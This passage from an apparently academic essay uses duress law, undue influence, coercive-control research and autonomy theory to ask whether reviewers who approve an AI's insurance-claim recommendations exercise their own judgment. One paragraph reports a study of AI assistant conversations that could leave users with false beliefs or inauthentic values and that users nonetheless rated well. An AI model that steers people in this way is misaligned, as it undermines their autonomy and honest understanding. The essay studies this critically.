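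The Privy Council's *Pao On and others v Lau Yiu Long and another* (1979) is the usual source for the signs of duress that courts look for. Lau's company had agreed to buy the Pao family's company in exchange for shares. The Paos then refused to complete the deal unless Lau guaranteed the price of those shares. He could have sued them, and he had his own lawyers, but he signed without protest because he thought the risk was small. The guaranteed price was $2.50 a share, and a year later the shares had fallen to 36 cents. The Privy Council rejected his claim of duress. It considered it relevant whether a person had protested, had an alternative such as a legal remedy, had independent advice, and had later taken steps to get out of the contract.

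A claims system can hide all of these signs. The reviewer can click a button to approve or fill in a form to override, but she can't record that she is approving under protest. Shippers who accepted a bad deal under protest in a case known as *The Cenk K* later escaped it. A protest button would be cheap to add and would show the insurer when reviewers approved recommendations they disagreed with. Reviewers who didn't use it might still disagree, especially if the protests went to the manager who handles discipline. A reviewer who has approved such files for months without complaint might also look as if she had accepted the arrangement, as the employee in *Stott* did, when she may just have given up.

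Courts can expect people under pressure to take difficult alternatives. In *Campbell Soup Co. v. Desatnick*, another of the American cases that Kiener and Patterson describe, the court said that an employee who thought his dismissal unlawful could have refused to sign an agreement and sued. A lawsuit might eventually get the reviewer her job back, but the patient would still go without another ten days of rehabilitation. To protect the patient, the reviewer needs an alternative she can use before the decision takes effect, such as passing the file to a colleague without using up an override.

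Kiener and Patterson think that courts are wrong to recognize duress only when refusing would be unreasonable. In their example, a factory urgently needs a part to meet a deadline, and its supplier demands five times the usual price. Paying and missing the deadline would both be ruinous, so the factory could reasonably refuse. They argue that the supplier is still coercing it. They draw on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined coercive *pressure* as the difference between the harm of refusing and the harm of complying, and coercive *burden* as the sum of the two.

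This is relevant to approvers. Suppose we score how bad approving and refusing would each be for a reviewer, using a single scale. For a reviewer who only has to fill in a short form to override, approving scores 0 and refusing scores 1. For a reviewer who risks her job if she refuses and will feel responsible for a patient's fall if she approves, approving scores 8 and refusing scores 9. The pressure to approve, which is the difference between the scores, is 1 in both cases, but the burden, which is their sum, is 1 in the first case and 17 in the second. An insurer that looked only at how strongly its rules push reviewers towards approval would treat the two cases alike.

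### A coerced choice is still a choice

Judges used to describe duress as overpowering the will. *The Defence of Duress in Criminal Law*, a guide for law students, quotes an older Irish formula that required threats "so great as to overbear the ordinary powers of human resistance". That wording could suggest that the coerced person doesn't really act.

The House of Lords took a different view in *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (1975). Members of the IRA had ordered Lynch to drive them to a garage, where they shot a police officer dead. Lynch said he feared they would shoot him if he refused. The judges accepted that a man in his position still meant to do what he did: "However great his reluctance, he would have intended to aid and abet." Lord Wilberforce used the Latin phrase *coactus volui*, roughly "I was forced, but I willed it". The driver acts knowingly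 and on purpose, and duress changes how the law treats the act.

The Lords allowed Lynch, who had helped with a murder, to plead duress. They reversed that ruling in *R v Howe* in 1987 (Roach, 2016, *Murder and the defence of duress*). *Howe* narrowed the range of crimes that duress can excuse, but it didn't bring back the idea that a coerced person has no will. Contract judges were slower to give that idea up, and still spoke of a coerced will in *Pao On*, four years after *Lynch*. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah attacked this language in 1982, and Kiener and Patterson agree with him. They argue that even someone with a gun to her head responds to reasons and makes a deliberate choice.

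The reviewer who has run out of overrides also makes a deliberate choice. She weighs her job against the patient's stay and clicks "approve". The insurer can truthfully say that a human made a decision, but she was deciding whether to break the cap on overrides. She had concluded that the patient needed ten more days, and the insurer's records attribute the opposite judgment to her.

A finding of duress would therefore be a reason not to attribute the decision to the person who signed, or not to hold her to it. It wouldn't show that nobody had made a decision. Whether the person behind the pressure must then answer for it is a separate matter. The absence of duress also doesn't show that an approver judged the case. Someone who approves every file unread because she is bored is under no duress, but her approval reflects no more judgment of the case than a frightened reviewer's does.

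Kiener and Patterson's own theory is that a party who applies duress loses the standing to hold the other person to their consent, because that consent was improperly obtained. Their account concerns someone trying to enforce a contract against the person who signed it, whereas the insurer uses the reviewer's signature against the patient or shows it to a regulator as proof of human oversight. The theory could plausibly be extended to the insurer's case. If the insurer's own penalties produced the signature, it seems wrong to let the insurer rely on it as evidence of independent judgment.

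### Wertheimer's two questions

In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave the most influential account of what makes pressure coercive in this sense. He asked whether the proposal was wrongful, and whether the person had an acceptable alternative or was entitled to give in. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Coercion*, illustrates the second question with examples. If someone threatens to trample a man's flowers unless he kills a person, he may not give in, but he may be entitled to damage a car if the alternative is losing an arm.

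By this reasoning, whether the reviewer may give in depends on the claim as well as the penalty. She might be entitled to approve a $40 underpayment rather than risk losing her job. It is much less clear that she may approve the discharge of a patient who can't yet walk, and she clearly may not if refusing would lose her only a small bonus.

The question about wrongfulness needs a baseline, because a threat proposes to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer proposes to make her better off if she agrees. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article began the modern debate, imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner says he won't do so tomorrow if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires.

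The same ambiguity arises in the claims office. Suppose the manager promises not to discipline reviewers who keep their overrides below 1%. If the insurer routinely disciplines reviewers for other trivial reasons, the promise is an offer compared with what normally happens. But if reviewers have a right to disagree with the AI in good faith, it is a threat. A deployer could make its threats look like offers by treating its staff badly for long enough, which is a good reason not to use common practice as the only baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted several baselines and thought the choice depended on what was at issue.

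The best baseline for judging whether an approver was coerced seems to be the job the deployer says she is doing. Kiener contrasts a boss who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". Theorists who build wrongfulness into their definition of coercion consider only the first coercive. If the reviewer's stated duty is to judge each claim, disciplining her for leaving files unread enforces that duty, but disciplining her for a well-supported fifth override punishes her for carrying it out. An insurer might reply that her real duty is to apply company policy, which is to follow the AI. That would defeat the charge of coercion, but the insurer could then no longer call her approvals independent human decisions.

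Other philosophers leave wrongfulness out of the definition of coercion. They count a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" as coercive even though it is legitimate. Their view fits better if one only wants to know whether the outcome depended on the reviewer's judgment. A lawful cap can prevent the same override as an unlawful one, and the patient goes home on the same day either way. Wrongfulness matters for deciding whom to blame, or whether the deployer may rely on the reviewer's signature. Most claims about workplace pressure fail because the pressure is not shown to be illegitimate, but illegitimacy is the element that matters least for telling whether a sign-off was meaningful.

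### If the pressure comes through software

One objection is that software can't threaten anyone, and the law does treat pressure from people differently from pressure from circumstances. *Duress of circumstances?* (2005), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, notes that Lord Bingham treated threats by humans as duress and other dangers as a matter for the related defence of necessity. Kiener reports that almost all theorists think only a person or a group can coerce someone.

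The objection is right about the AI, but the pressure on the reviewer comes from the insurer, even when software delivers it. If a dashboard turns red at her fourth override, someone at the insurer chose that threshold and decided what happens to reviewers who reach it. The pressure still comes from the insurer if a program calculates the threshold from past data and emails the warning without a manager's involvement, because the insurer chose to use the program for discipline and could switch it off.

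Sometimes, however, nobody applies the pressure. Suppose two colleagues are ill, and a doctor is alone on a night shift with 30 scans that an AI has marked as urgent. She has to rely on the AI for some of them. Wertheimer argued that bad circumstances shouldn't in themselves invalidate consent, since people in trouble need the power to make binding choices. A cancer patient would rather not need chemotherapy, but wants to be able to authorise it. For similar reasons, the doctor's sign-off should probably count, and patients would be worse off if it didn't. It may still involve little judgment about any single scan. If the hospital understaffs the shift every night, the shortage starts to look like a working condition that the hospital has chosen.

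Galoob and Sheley (2022) argue in *Reconceiving Coercion-Based Criminal Defenses* that tests that look for a wrongful threat don't account for the background balance of power, and so work badly when one party controls another without any single threat that a court could examine.

### Trust without a threat

Many approvers feel no pressure because they trust the system. Their situation is closer to undue influence, the doctrine about abused trust or dependence. The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2001. It concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts.

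It is difficult to prove what went on inside a marriage, so courts will presume undue influence if the wife placed trust and confidence in her husband over their finances and the transaction calls for an explanation, as an ordinary birthday present would not. The presumption stands unless someone produces evidence against it. It can apply even if the influential party did not behave badly. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood gave most of her property to its mother superior. Nobody accused the mother superior of wrongdoing. The judges still thought the gifts open to challenge, and the woman lost only because she had waited too long.

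The parallel with AI is fairly close. Suppose the insurer trains its reviewers to regard the system as highly accurate, and most of the overrides they try turn out to be mistakes. They come to trust it, and the insurer saves money whenever they approve a denial. This can happen without any threat or bad intention. The law doesn't treat trust as a defect in itself, and neither should anyone assessing these approvals. But when an approval calls for an explanation, such as one ending rehabilitation for a patient who still needs intravenous antibiotics, the deployer could reasonably have to show that the reviewer used her own judgment.

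This helps with the surgeon who depends on an AI overlay. Her operation needs no explanation if it agrees with the biopsy and the patient's symptoms, but it would need one if she cut where every other source of evidence showed healthy tissue.

Courts are unlikely to apply undue influence to the claims reviewer. The doctrine protects people who harm their own interests because they trusted someone, but when the reviewer's trust is misplaced, the patient bears the loss. Independent advice, the remedy that courts encourage, still suits the reviewer's situation well. Under *Etridge*, a solicitor should meet the wife without her husband present, explain the documents and the risks, and make clear that she has a choice. The bank has to supply the financial information the solicitor needs.

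For an approver, the equivalent would be a colleague who reads the file without seeing the AI's recommendation, has no stake in how fast the queue moves, and gives an opinion before the decision takes effect. A colleague who had seen the recommendation first might anchor on it, as the approver did. A second copy of the same model wouldn't be usefully independent, and an audit six months later would come too late to help the patient.

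If the colleague spent ten minutes on each of the day's 400 claims, the advice would take almost 67 hours. Limiting it to the 20 approvals most in need of an explanation would reduce this to three hours and 20 minutes, but someone other than the AI would have to pick the 20.

Advice can also fail to help because, as Lord Nicholls pointed out in *Etridge*, a person may understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence. A reviewer could likewise be thoroughly briefed on the system's error rate and still approve whatever it recommends. Under *Etridge*, a bank can normally rely on the solicitor's written confirmation that the wife has had advice, but the solicitor may also sign without much thought. An insurer would face this problem with both the reviewer and the advising colleague if it gave the colleague a quota of 400 files a day.

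## What research on coercive control adds

A court that hears a claim of duress looks for a threat and asks what the person did because of it, but sometimes there is no threat. Suppose the insurer never caps overrides. In January the claims reviewer overrides 12 recommendations a day, and her manager questions her about every one. In February she is moved to the late shift, and nobody says why. In March a colleague who overrode even more often loses her job, again without explanation. By June the reviewer overrides four recommendations a day, and her manager hasn't mentioned overrides for weeks.

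An auditor who looked only at June would find no threats, punishments or complaints. Domestic abuse researchers have spent decades studying a far more serious version of this problem, in which one person controls another so thoroughly that threats become unnecessary.

### From prison camps to the home

One forerunner of their work came from the US Air Force. After the Korean War, the Chinese returned 235 captured airmen, about half of whom had faced attempts to extort false confessions. In *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), the social scientist Albert Biderman sorted the captors' methods into eight groups: isolation, control over what prisoners could perceive, exhaustion, threats, occasional favours, displays of total power and knowledge, degradation, and the enforcement of trivial rules.

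Biderman left physical torture off the list, although many of the prisoners had suffered it, because he thought it neither necessary nor particularly effective. Attempts to get a confession by violence were especially likely to fail completely. Making a prisoner stand at attention for very long periods gave interrogators several advantages. The pain seemed to come from the prisoner's own effort to stay upright, so he was fighting himself as much as the interrogator. As long as he stood, he was assuming that the interrogator could do something worse to him, which often wasn't true. Prisoners who later went home could truthfully say that nobody had laid a hand on them.

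The interrogators also seldom said what they wanted a prisoner to confess. He had to work it out by trial and error, and many prisoners were gratified when they got it right.

In a 2007 book, the sociologist Evan Stark described this kind of patterned control in abusive relationships. He thought abusers relied mainly on regulating everyday behaviour, such as how a woman dressed, cooked or looked after her children. A Government of Canada research paper summarises his view that such control is a crime against liberty, and that its harms build up over time in a way no single event can explain.

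Mary Ann Dutton and Lisa Goodman broke coercion down into parts that researchers could measure. In their model, an abuser makes a demand, backs it with a credible threat, and watches to see whether the victim obeys. The victim then complies, resists or does some of both. Beforehand, the abuser may "set the stage" by creating vulnerabilities, wearing down resistance, or showing that he is able and willing to punish. Surveillance is essential to the model because an abuser cannot punish refusal without finding out about it. Dutton, Goodman and Schmidt (2005) turned the model into a questionnaire in *Development and Validation of a Coercive Control Measure for Intimate Partner Violence*.

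In these terms, the events of January to March set the stage for the claims reviewer. By June, she still knows what the insurer seems to want and what might happen if she refuses, so nobody needs to tell her.

### An offence defined by a pattern

British police used to deal with domestic abuse one incident at a time. Stark and Hester (2019), in *Coercive Control*, describe research in Northumberland that found more than 96% of cases reported to the police ended without a conviction or punishment. Officers treated each call as new, so a man was no more likely to face criminal sanctions after his 50th offence than after his first. Abusive men in counselling also described their violence as a series of unconnected incidents, which made it easier to play down.

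Parliament responded with section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, which covers England and Wales. A person commits the offence by repeatedly or continuously behaving in a controlling or coercive way towards someone to whom they are "personally connected". The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, meaning that the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their usual daily activities. It is an offence only if the offender knew or ought to have known that the behaviour would have a serious effect. The maximum sentence is five years. A defendant who believed they were acting in the victim's best interests, and whose behaviour was reasonable in the circumstances, has a defence unless they made the victim fear violence.

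The claims reviewer's situation falls well outside this offence. The law's list of personal connections covers current and former spouses and partners, people who share responsibility for a child, and relatives, but not employers. An unwelcome shift is also unlikely to cause the serious alarm or distress that the law requires.

The rule about what an offender ought to know is more useful to her. The test is what a reasonable person with the same information would know. An insurer that logs every override, shift change and dismissal has the information to notice that reviewers disagree with the AI less often after managers question them. If it applied this standard to itself, it couldn't excuse the result just by saying nobody intended it.

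### Why duress defences miss it

Galoob and Sheley compare two American defendants. Joseph Toscano, a chiropractor, faced a single threat tied to one demand. He signed a false injury report for an insurance fraud after a gangster's brother warned him that he and his wife would "jump at shadows" when they left home. An appeal court reversed his conviction because the warning was enough to let him argue duress.

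The other defendant, G.M., had a husband who beat her, raped her and imprisoned her for weekends at a time. He waited outside her workplace so she couldn't get away, and he made her do sex work and buy his drugs. Police arrested her six times in 1997 and 1998. Galoob and Sheley think that a duress defence would probably not have covered her. A court would have looked for a specific threat behind each offence and for imminent harm, and asked whether she had another way out. Her husband had threatened her children, but they were in the Dominican Republic, which a court would probably have considered too far away. Years of abuse can make a real way out seem closed, but a court that considers only the moment of the offence will miss this, so an abuser can weaken his victim's defence by controlling her more completely.

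They illustrate this with two invented versions of the case. In one, the husband remarks to nobody in particular that it would be nice to have some drugs that evening, and G.M. gets them because she knows what he wants. In the other, he threatens to hurt her children unless she gets them. She could probably plead duress only in the second version, although he controls her at least as much in the first.

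Galoob and Sheley prefer the philosopher Scott Anderson's account, in which coercion means using power to determine, through enforceable constraints, what another person will or won't do. Threats are only one way to use such power. On this account, whether the reviewer is free to disagree in June depends more on what the insurer could and would do if she went back to 12 overrides a day, and less on when she was last threatened.

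This account has limits when applied to an office. Anderson's central examples are force and imprisonment, and power over someone's shifts is much less severe. Galoob and Sheley also argue that a victim can be coerced without feeling any pressure, if abuse has led her to adopt the abuser's goals. That is convincing for G.M., given what her husband did to her. But a reviewer who feels no pressure may have learned that the AI was usually right.

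### Measuring a pattern

Dutton and colleagues tested their questionnaire on 757 adults in and around Boston and Washington. Some had suffered partner violence, some had committed it, many had experienced both, and others neither. The questionnaire covers 48 kinds of demand, 31 threats and 13 forms of surveillance, such as checking receipts or following someone. One surveillance item covers partners who didn't need to check and just acted as if they knew. People with higher coercion scores reported more post-traumatic stress, depression and fear. The links with post-traumatic stress and fear held after the researchers accounted for physical, sexual and psychological abuse, but the link with depression didn't.

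Wilson and Timmons Fritz (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships Scale*, gave a version of the questionnaire to 541 people in Canada and the United States, most of them online workers. They changed the questions from whether each behaviour had happened to how often. The answers fitted the model's predicted structure, and scores for suffering coercion accounted for 42% of the variation in post-traumatic stress symptoms.

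The evidence that the questionnaire measures control separately from violence is weaker. Scores for suffering coercion correlated at 0.68 with another checklist of controlling behaviour and at 0.71 with that checklist's questions about physical violence. The full checklist covers both controlling and violent acts, so neither figure separates the two. When 42 students repeated the questionnaire two weeks later, reports of their own behaviour were fairly stable (a correlation of 0.79), but reports of their partners' behaviour were less so (0.62). There is also no agreed score above which a relationship counts as highly coercive.

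Researchers don't agree on which questionnaire to use either. In a 2023 meta-analysis, *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control*, 17 studies used a set of questions about domination and isolation from a wider inventory, while many others used scales that no other study in the review used.

Official statistics have had similar trouble. In a two-year trial, the Crime Survey for England and Wales randomly gave respondents either its old questions about non-physical abuse or new ones about controlling or coercive behaviour. Afterwards, the UK's statistics office was still unsure whether the new questions adequately captured victims of the offence (ONS, 2019). A later overhaul of the survey raised the estimated number of adults who had experienced domestic abuse since the age of 16 from 10 million to more than 12 million, according to the BBC's *Millions more counted as domestic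 abuse victims as definition widens*.

The charity Women's Aid has objected to the ONS publishing figures on how common abusive behaviours are without figures on their impact. It argues that this understates the difference between women's and men's experiences, and that the data still don't capture coercive control. In *Development and Validation of the Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale*, McLindon, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed 765 Australian women to try to measure how common 31 abusive behaviours were and what effects they had.

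Researchers surveying approvers could easily make the mistake that Women's Aid describes. If they asked only whether managers monitored approvers' work, nearly everyone would say yes, including people who overrode the AI whenever they liked. They would also need to ask whether approvers had accepted recommendations they believed were wrong, how often, and what they thought would have happened if they had refused.

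Such a survey would also have to allow for partial resistance. People often asked Biderman how many airmen had confessed and how many had resisted, and he thought the question had no good answer. Some airmen wrote a confession but refused to sign it, and others filled theirs with obvious contradictions. He concluded that one could truthfully say either that all had resisted or that all had complied. A claims reviewer might similarly approve a denial and add a note to the file that will help the patient appeal, while the insurer's approval records would show only that she agreed with the AI.

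### Questions about an approver's job

The research suggests several things to ask about an approver's working conditions, none of which depends on finding a threat.

One thing this research adds is attention to the purpose of monitoring. In Dutton and colleagues' model, an abuser watches his victim to find out whether she has obeyed. If the reviewer's manager reads all four of her daily overrides and none of her 396 approvals, he can find out that she disagreed with the AI but not that she wrongly approved something. If he instead read 20 of the day's 400 decisions at random, most would be approvals, and he would see one of her overrides about once every five days. Reading every override can still be sensible, because disagreements may expose faults in the system. But agreeing with the AI is safer for her unless he also looks for approvals she should have refused and takes those just as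 seriously.

Another is whom she can talk to. Biderman thought that isolation deprived prisoners of social support and made them dependent on the interrogator, and that barren surroundings removed distractions from what the captor wanted them to notice. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary, and can't call the patient's doctor or ask a colleague, has few ways to find out if the summary is wrong. She also may not know that other people share her doubts. If ten reviewers each suspect that the AI underestimates how long hip patients take to recover, but never discuss it, each has only a handful of her own cases to weigh against the system's prediction. Working from home needn't isolate her if she can call the doctor or a colleague and has time to do so.

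Her dependence on the tool also matters. Stark and Hester quote a British government definition under which controlling behaviour includes depriving people of "the means needed for independence, resistance and escape". For a reviewer, the means of resistance include the original medical file, the skill to assess it and enough time to read it. One test is whether she could decide a claim properly when the AI was down. Failing doesn't prove that anyone controls her, since the surgeon who relies on an AI overlay would fail too. Failing is more worrying if the insurer has hidden the original files or stopped training its reviewers to assess them, and also makes things difficult for those who disagree.

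Finally, can the reviewer predict what will get her into trouble? Biderman's list includes vague threats and "mysterious changes of treatment". It also includes occasional favours, which he thought made it harder for prisoners to adjust to hardship. An explicit cap of four overrides is a bad rule, but under it the reviewer at least knows she can safely make four. If the insurer only asks her to override "responsibly", and sometimes moves people to worse shifts without saying why, she may stop at one or two. The insurer could then truthfully say that it had no limit on overrides and had never told anyone to approve a claim. It could remove much of the uncertainty by stating in advance which overrides would lead to discipline and explaining any change to a reviewer's shift.

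There is some workplace evidence of sanctions and pressure from managers. Former NaviHealth employees described discipline, and staff in Polish job centres were discouraged from overriding the system. It is unclear from these accounts whether the staff were also isolated or whether the punishments were unpredictable. NaviHealth's explicit numerical target may have made punishments there quite predictable.

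### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with domestic abuse has clear limits. G.M. had reason to fear for her life, while the reviewer fears for her job. Dutton and colleagues' list of demands includes eating, sleeping, bathing and raising children, whereas the insurer wants to influence one kind of decision during working hours. The reviewer can also resign, although she might lose a lot by doing so. Stark connected coercive control with inequality between women and men, which may have no equivalent in a claims office.

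There may not even be a controlling person. The manager who questioned the reviewer's overrides, the scheduler who moved her to the late shift and the executive who dismissed her colleague may never have discussed her. In that case nobody designed the pattern she has seen, but her overrides still fall from 12 to four. If she was right about the other eight, patients lose care they should have had. Whether anyone planned this matters mainly for blame, as does the wrongfulness of a threat.

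A more serious objection is that borrowing the term trivialises abuse. Calling an unpleasant office "coercive control" puts it alongside rape and imprisonment, and makes the term less useful to people who need the police to take it seriously. Section 76 itself raised similar worries. Stark and Hester report that early critics feared a law broad enough to cover "psychological abuse" would let men claim that their female partners were controlling them, and would give police another reason to neglect ordinary assaults. If the term can become too broad within the home, extending it to offices would make that problem worse.

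This objection seems right about the term. The claims reviewer isn't a victim of coercive control, and it would be better not to call her one. But the objection doesn't count against the method of looking at a pattern over time rather than at a single approval. Police in Northumberland missed chronic abusers because they treated every call as the first. An auditor who checks approvals one at a time could likewise find each one defensible and never notice that the reviewer has stopped disagreeing.

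To look at the pattern, the insurer would compare her overrides over several months with the dates on which managers questioned her, changed her shifts or dismissed her colleagues. This would show that her overrides fell from 12 a day to four, but it wouldn't explain why. The AI may have improved, or she may have learned that many of her early overrides were mistakes. To find out, the insurer could give the same 200 files to experienced reviewers and to newcomers with the same training whose overrides nobody has yet questioned. Independent clinicians could supply the right answers. If the experienced reviewers did better, the fall would probably reflect learning. If the newcomers correctly rejected recommendations that the experienced reviewers approved, something about the job would seem to have made people worse at overriding the AI when it is wrong.

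Even then, the insurer wouldn't know whether each experienced reviewer had approved recommendations they knew were wrong or no longer saw anything wrong with them.

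## Relational autonomy and whether a judgment is the approver's own

A reviewer who knowingly approves bad recommendations still has a judgment of her own, which she hides. A reviewer who has stopped seeing anything wrong with them is a harder case. She agrees with everything she signs and could honestly tell an auditor that each approval reflected her own view.

Philosophers discuss cases like hers as questions of autonomy, or self-government, which means acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. They mostly write about desires and ways of life, such as a wife's wish to obey her husband, and these are only partly similar to a judgment about an insurance claim.

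### Why sincere agreement is too easy a test

Since the 1970s, most theories of autonomy have been *procedural*, meaning that a choice counts as autonomous if the person reflects on it in the right way, whatever she chooses. Harry Frankfurt held that a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. Gerald Dworkin held that people govern themselves by reflecting on their desires and revising them where necessary.

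Natalie Stoljar describes the standard counterexample to Frankfurt's test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife" buys the clothes her husband likes and moves to a new city for his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is entirely happy with this, so the test seems to count her as autonomous.

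The claims reviewer could pass in the same way. Suppose she thinks the AI knows best, likes working with it, and has no wish to be more sceptical. She identifies wholeheartedly with her habit of agreeing, but she would do so just as much if the vendor retrained the AI overnight and it began recommending the opposite on every file.

Some evidence suggests that people approve of interactions they have reason to regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgments that weren't authentically theirs, or actions that didn't fit their values. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases. In a separate set of user feedback, however, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for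 this kind of harm. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured potential harm, and the users were seeking help with their own lives, but it suggests that an approver's satisfaction when she clicks is weak evidence that the judgment is hers.

### How she came to agree

John Christman's theory adds the person's history. On his account, a desire is authentic if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how she came to have it. Alienation can be a negative judgment about the desire or a negative emotional reaction to it.

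The insurer has the records to try this. It could show the reviewer how her overrides fell after her manager began questioning them, and what independent clinicians think of the recommendations she no longer rejects. If she replies that most of her early overrides were mistakes, and the clinicians agree, she accepts how her view was formed. If she is dismayed, her recent approvals weren't authentically hers, even if they were sincere.

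Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, draws a similar lesson from Christman. To find out whether an AI system manipulates its users, one has to give them an opportunity to reflect critically and see whether they still endorse their decisions, not just watch what they do. A reviewer with 72 seconds per claim doesn't normally get that opportunity at work, and she may not answer candidly if her manager asks whether she endorses her decisions.

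Christman's test can fail when conditioning is thorough enough, as Paul Benson argued. His example is a college student who excels at her studies but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so deeply that she might not object to them even if she saw how she had acquired them. Similarly, a reviewer who learned from the AI what a doubtful claim looks like has no earlier standard to compare with the AI's, and may find nothing wrong with her training. The test should work better for someone who judged claims before the AI arrived.

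### What she is in a position to do

Marina Oshana thinks that autonomy depends on a person's actual situation as well as her state of mind. It requires *de facto* power and authority over the important matters in one's life. In Oshana's view, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Likewise, a newly released prisoner who can think for himself is autonomous even if he would prefer to go back to prison.

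This makes Oshana's theory *constitutively* relational, meaning that a person's social position is part of what autonomy is. On a merely causal view, such as Marilyn Friedman's, bad relationships can damage someone's ability to reflect, but a person who keeps that ability despite them can still be autonomous.

Oshana's theory is about whole lives, and her examples include feudal serfs. But the reviewer can resign, and the insurer doesn't control where she lives or how she raises her children. A version of the theory limited to her job would require her to have the standing and the options to decide a claim differently. She lacks them if her manager reverses her overrides or she has used up her quota.

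That seems right about who controls the outcome, but less so about whose judgment it is. The NaviHealth staff who recorded that patients weren't ready to leave had little power over what happened next, but those judgments were plainly their own.

Oshana's emphasis on actual power is still a useful corrective to asking approvers how they feel. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, separates *material* autonomy, meaning real authority to decide and the practical capacity to use it, from *perceived* autonomy, the subjective sense of freedom. Researchers often fail to distinguish the two. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed 161 papers from 32 years and found that researchers used "autonomy" and "agency" to mean many different things, often without defining them. Papers on games, social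 media and entertainment were usually about how free and in control people felt, while papers on ageing and accessibility commonly dealt with material constraints.

An insurer could exploit this confusion unintentionally. If it let the reviewer reorder her queue and reword the denial letters, she might report feeling more in control in a staff survey, but no patient would get a different decision.

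### Whether she answers for it

Andrea Westlund argues that self-government depends on whether a person holds herself answerable for what she does. Such a person treats a legitimate request for reasons as addressed to her and feels that she owes a response. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011), Westlund allows that someone can defer a great deal and still be answerable for deferring. Deference undermines autonomy only when it is "deep", meaning that the person hears every challenge as meant for somebody else.

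Suppose a patient's daughter phones to ask why the insurer will stop paying on Friday. One reviewer replies that the system calculated the date, and thinks that settles the matter. Another says she followed the system because it is usually right about hip operations, but she didn't know that the patient can't manage the stairs at home, and she will look at the file again. Both reviewers had deferred to the system to the same extent before the call, but only the first reviewer's deference was deep.

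The ability to give reasons doesn't show which kind of reviewer someone is. Westlund points out that a deeply deferential person may be quite capable of examining objections and constructing arguments, but doesn't expect herself to. An AI's explanations make this problem worse because an approver can pass them on, as experts did in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues when they repeated an agent's arguments as their own. A better test would be to raise an objection that the AI's explanation doesn't cover and see whether the reviewer reopens the file. A reviewer can also fail by being too confident. On Westlund's account, answerability takes some humility, since a person who can't imagine being wrong isn't really listening to the objection.

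Westlund also distinguishes someone who is answerable but has never faced a challenge from someone who isn't answerable at all. The two look identical in an approval log, so the insurer would have to challenge some approvals to tell them apart.

In her chapter *Answerability*, Stoljar objects that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy. The claims office case gives this some support, because a reviewer could discuss the stairs with the daughter honestly and at length, agree that the decision was wrong, and still be unable to change it.

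### Three dimensions

Catriona Mackenzie proposes that these theories describe different dimensions of autonomy. *Self-determination* is having the opportunities to make important decisions and carry them out, which is Oshana's concern. *Self-governance* is having the skills and capacities to do so, which procedural theories emphasise. *Self-authorisation* is regarding oneself as having the authority to decide, which corresponds to accounts like Westlund's.

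A meaningful sign-off requires the power to refuse and the ability to judge a case. Self-authorisation adds to these conditions, because a reviewer with plenty of time, good training and the final say may still think it isn't her place to disagree with a system that experts designed.

Another of Benson's examples shows how someone might come to feel this way. A physician regards his excitable, passionate wife as psychologically unstable. She trusts him, and the scientific establishment of the day agrees with him, so she loses faith in her own judgment although her ability to reason is intact. An insurer could have a similar, milder effect on its reviewers by presenting its AI as nearly infallible and every override as a probable human error.

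Some overrides are human errors. On Carolyn McLeod's account, autonomy requires justified self-trust, and people can overestimate their competence as well as underestimate it. A reviewer who judges 60% of a certain type of claim correctly, when the AI judges 95% correctly, should doubt herself. To know whether she has too little confidence or too much, she needs to see how she does on files with known answers.

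### When she no longer wants to disagree

Jon Elster's classic example of an *adaptive preference* is the fox who can't reach some grapes and so stops wanting them. For Elster, the fox's preference changes unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting what he can't have, unlike a change that comes from learning that the grapes are sour. The reviewer faces a similar discomfort each time she approves a recommendation she thinks is wrong, and she can escape it by coming to think that the recommendations are right.

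Limited options can have this effect even without a penalty. Prunkl suggests that algorithms that preselect what people see may lead them to adapt their preferences, and that automation bias could reinforce this. After a year of seeing only such plans, the two reviewers who never saw one with a home nurse might no longer think to want a nurse for a patient.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Serene Khader defends a "weak perfectionist" account of adaptive preferences, which relies on some idea of what is good for people. On her account, adaptive preferences are compatible with both autonomy and agency, whereas many philosophers treat them as a clear case of lost autonomy. This is helpful for criticising the reviewer's situation, because one can say that the office has taught her a bad preference for agreement, and that it should change, without saying that she has lost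 the capacity to think. The main difference is that Khader is interested in the good of the people who have the preferences, while in the claims office the patients bear most of the loss.

The insurer could learn more by removing the pressure, for example by moving the reviewer for three months to a team where nobody questions overrides and colleagues discuss doubtful files. If she goes back to 12 good overrides a day in the first week, she had probably been holding back. If the overrides return slowly, she may have had to relearn what she used to notice. If they never return, and clinicians agree with her approvals, she had stopped overriding because she had learned that the AI was right. The timing is only a clue, because a frightened reviewer might also take two months to trust her new manager.

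### Where the theories disagree

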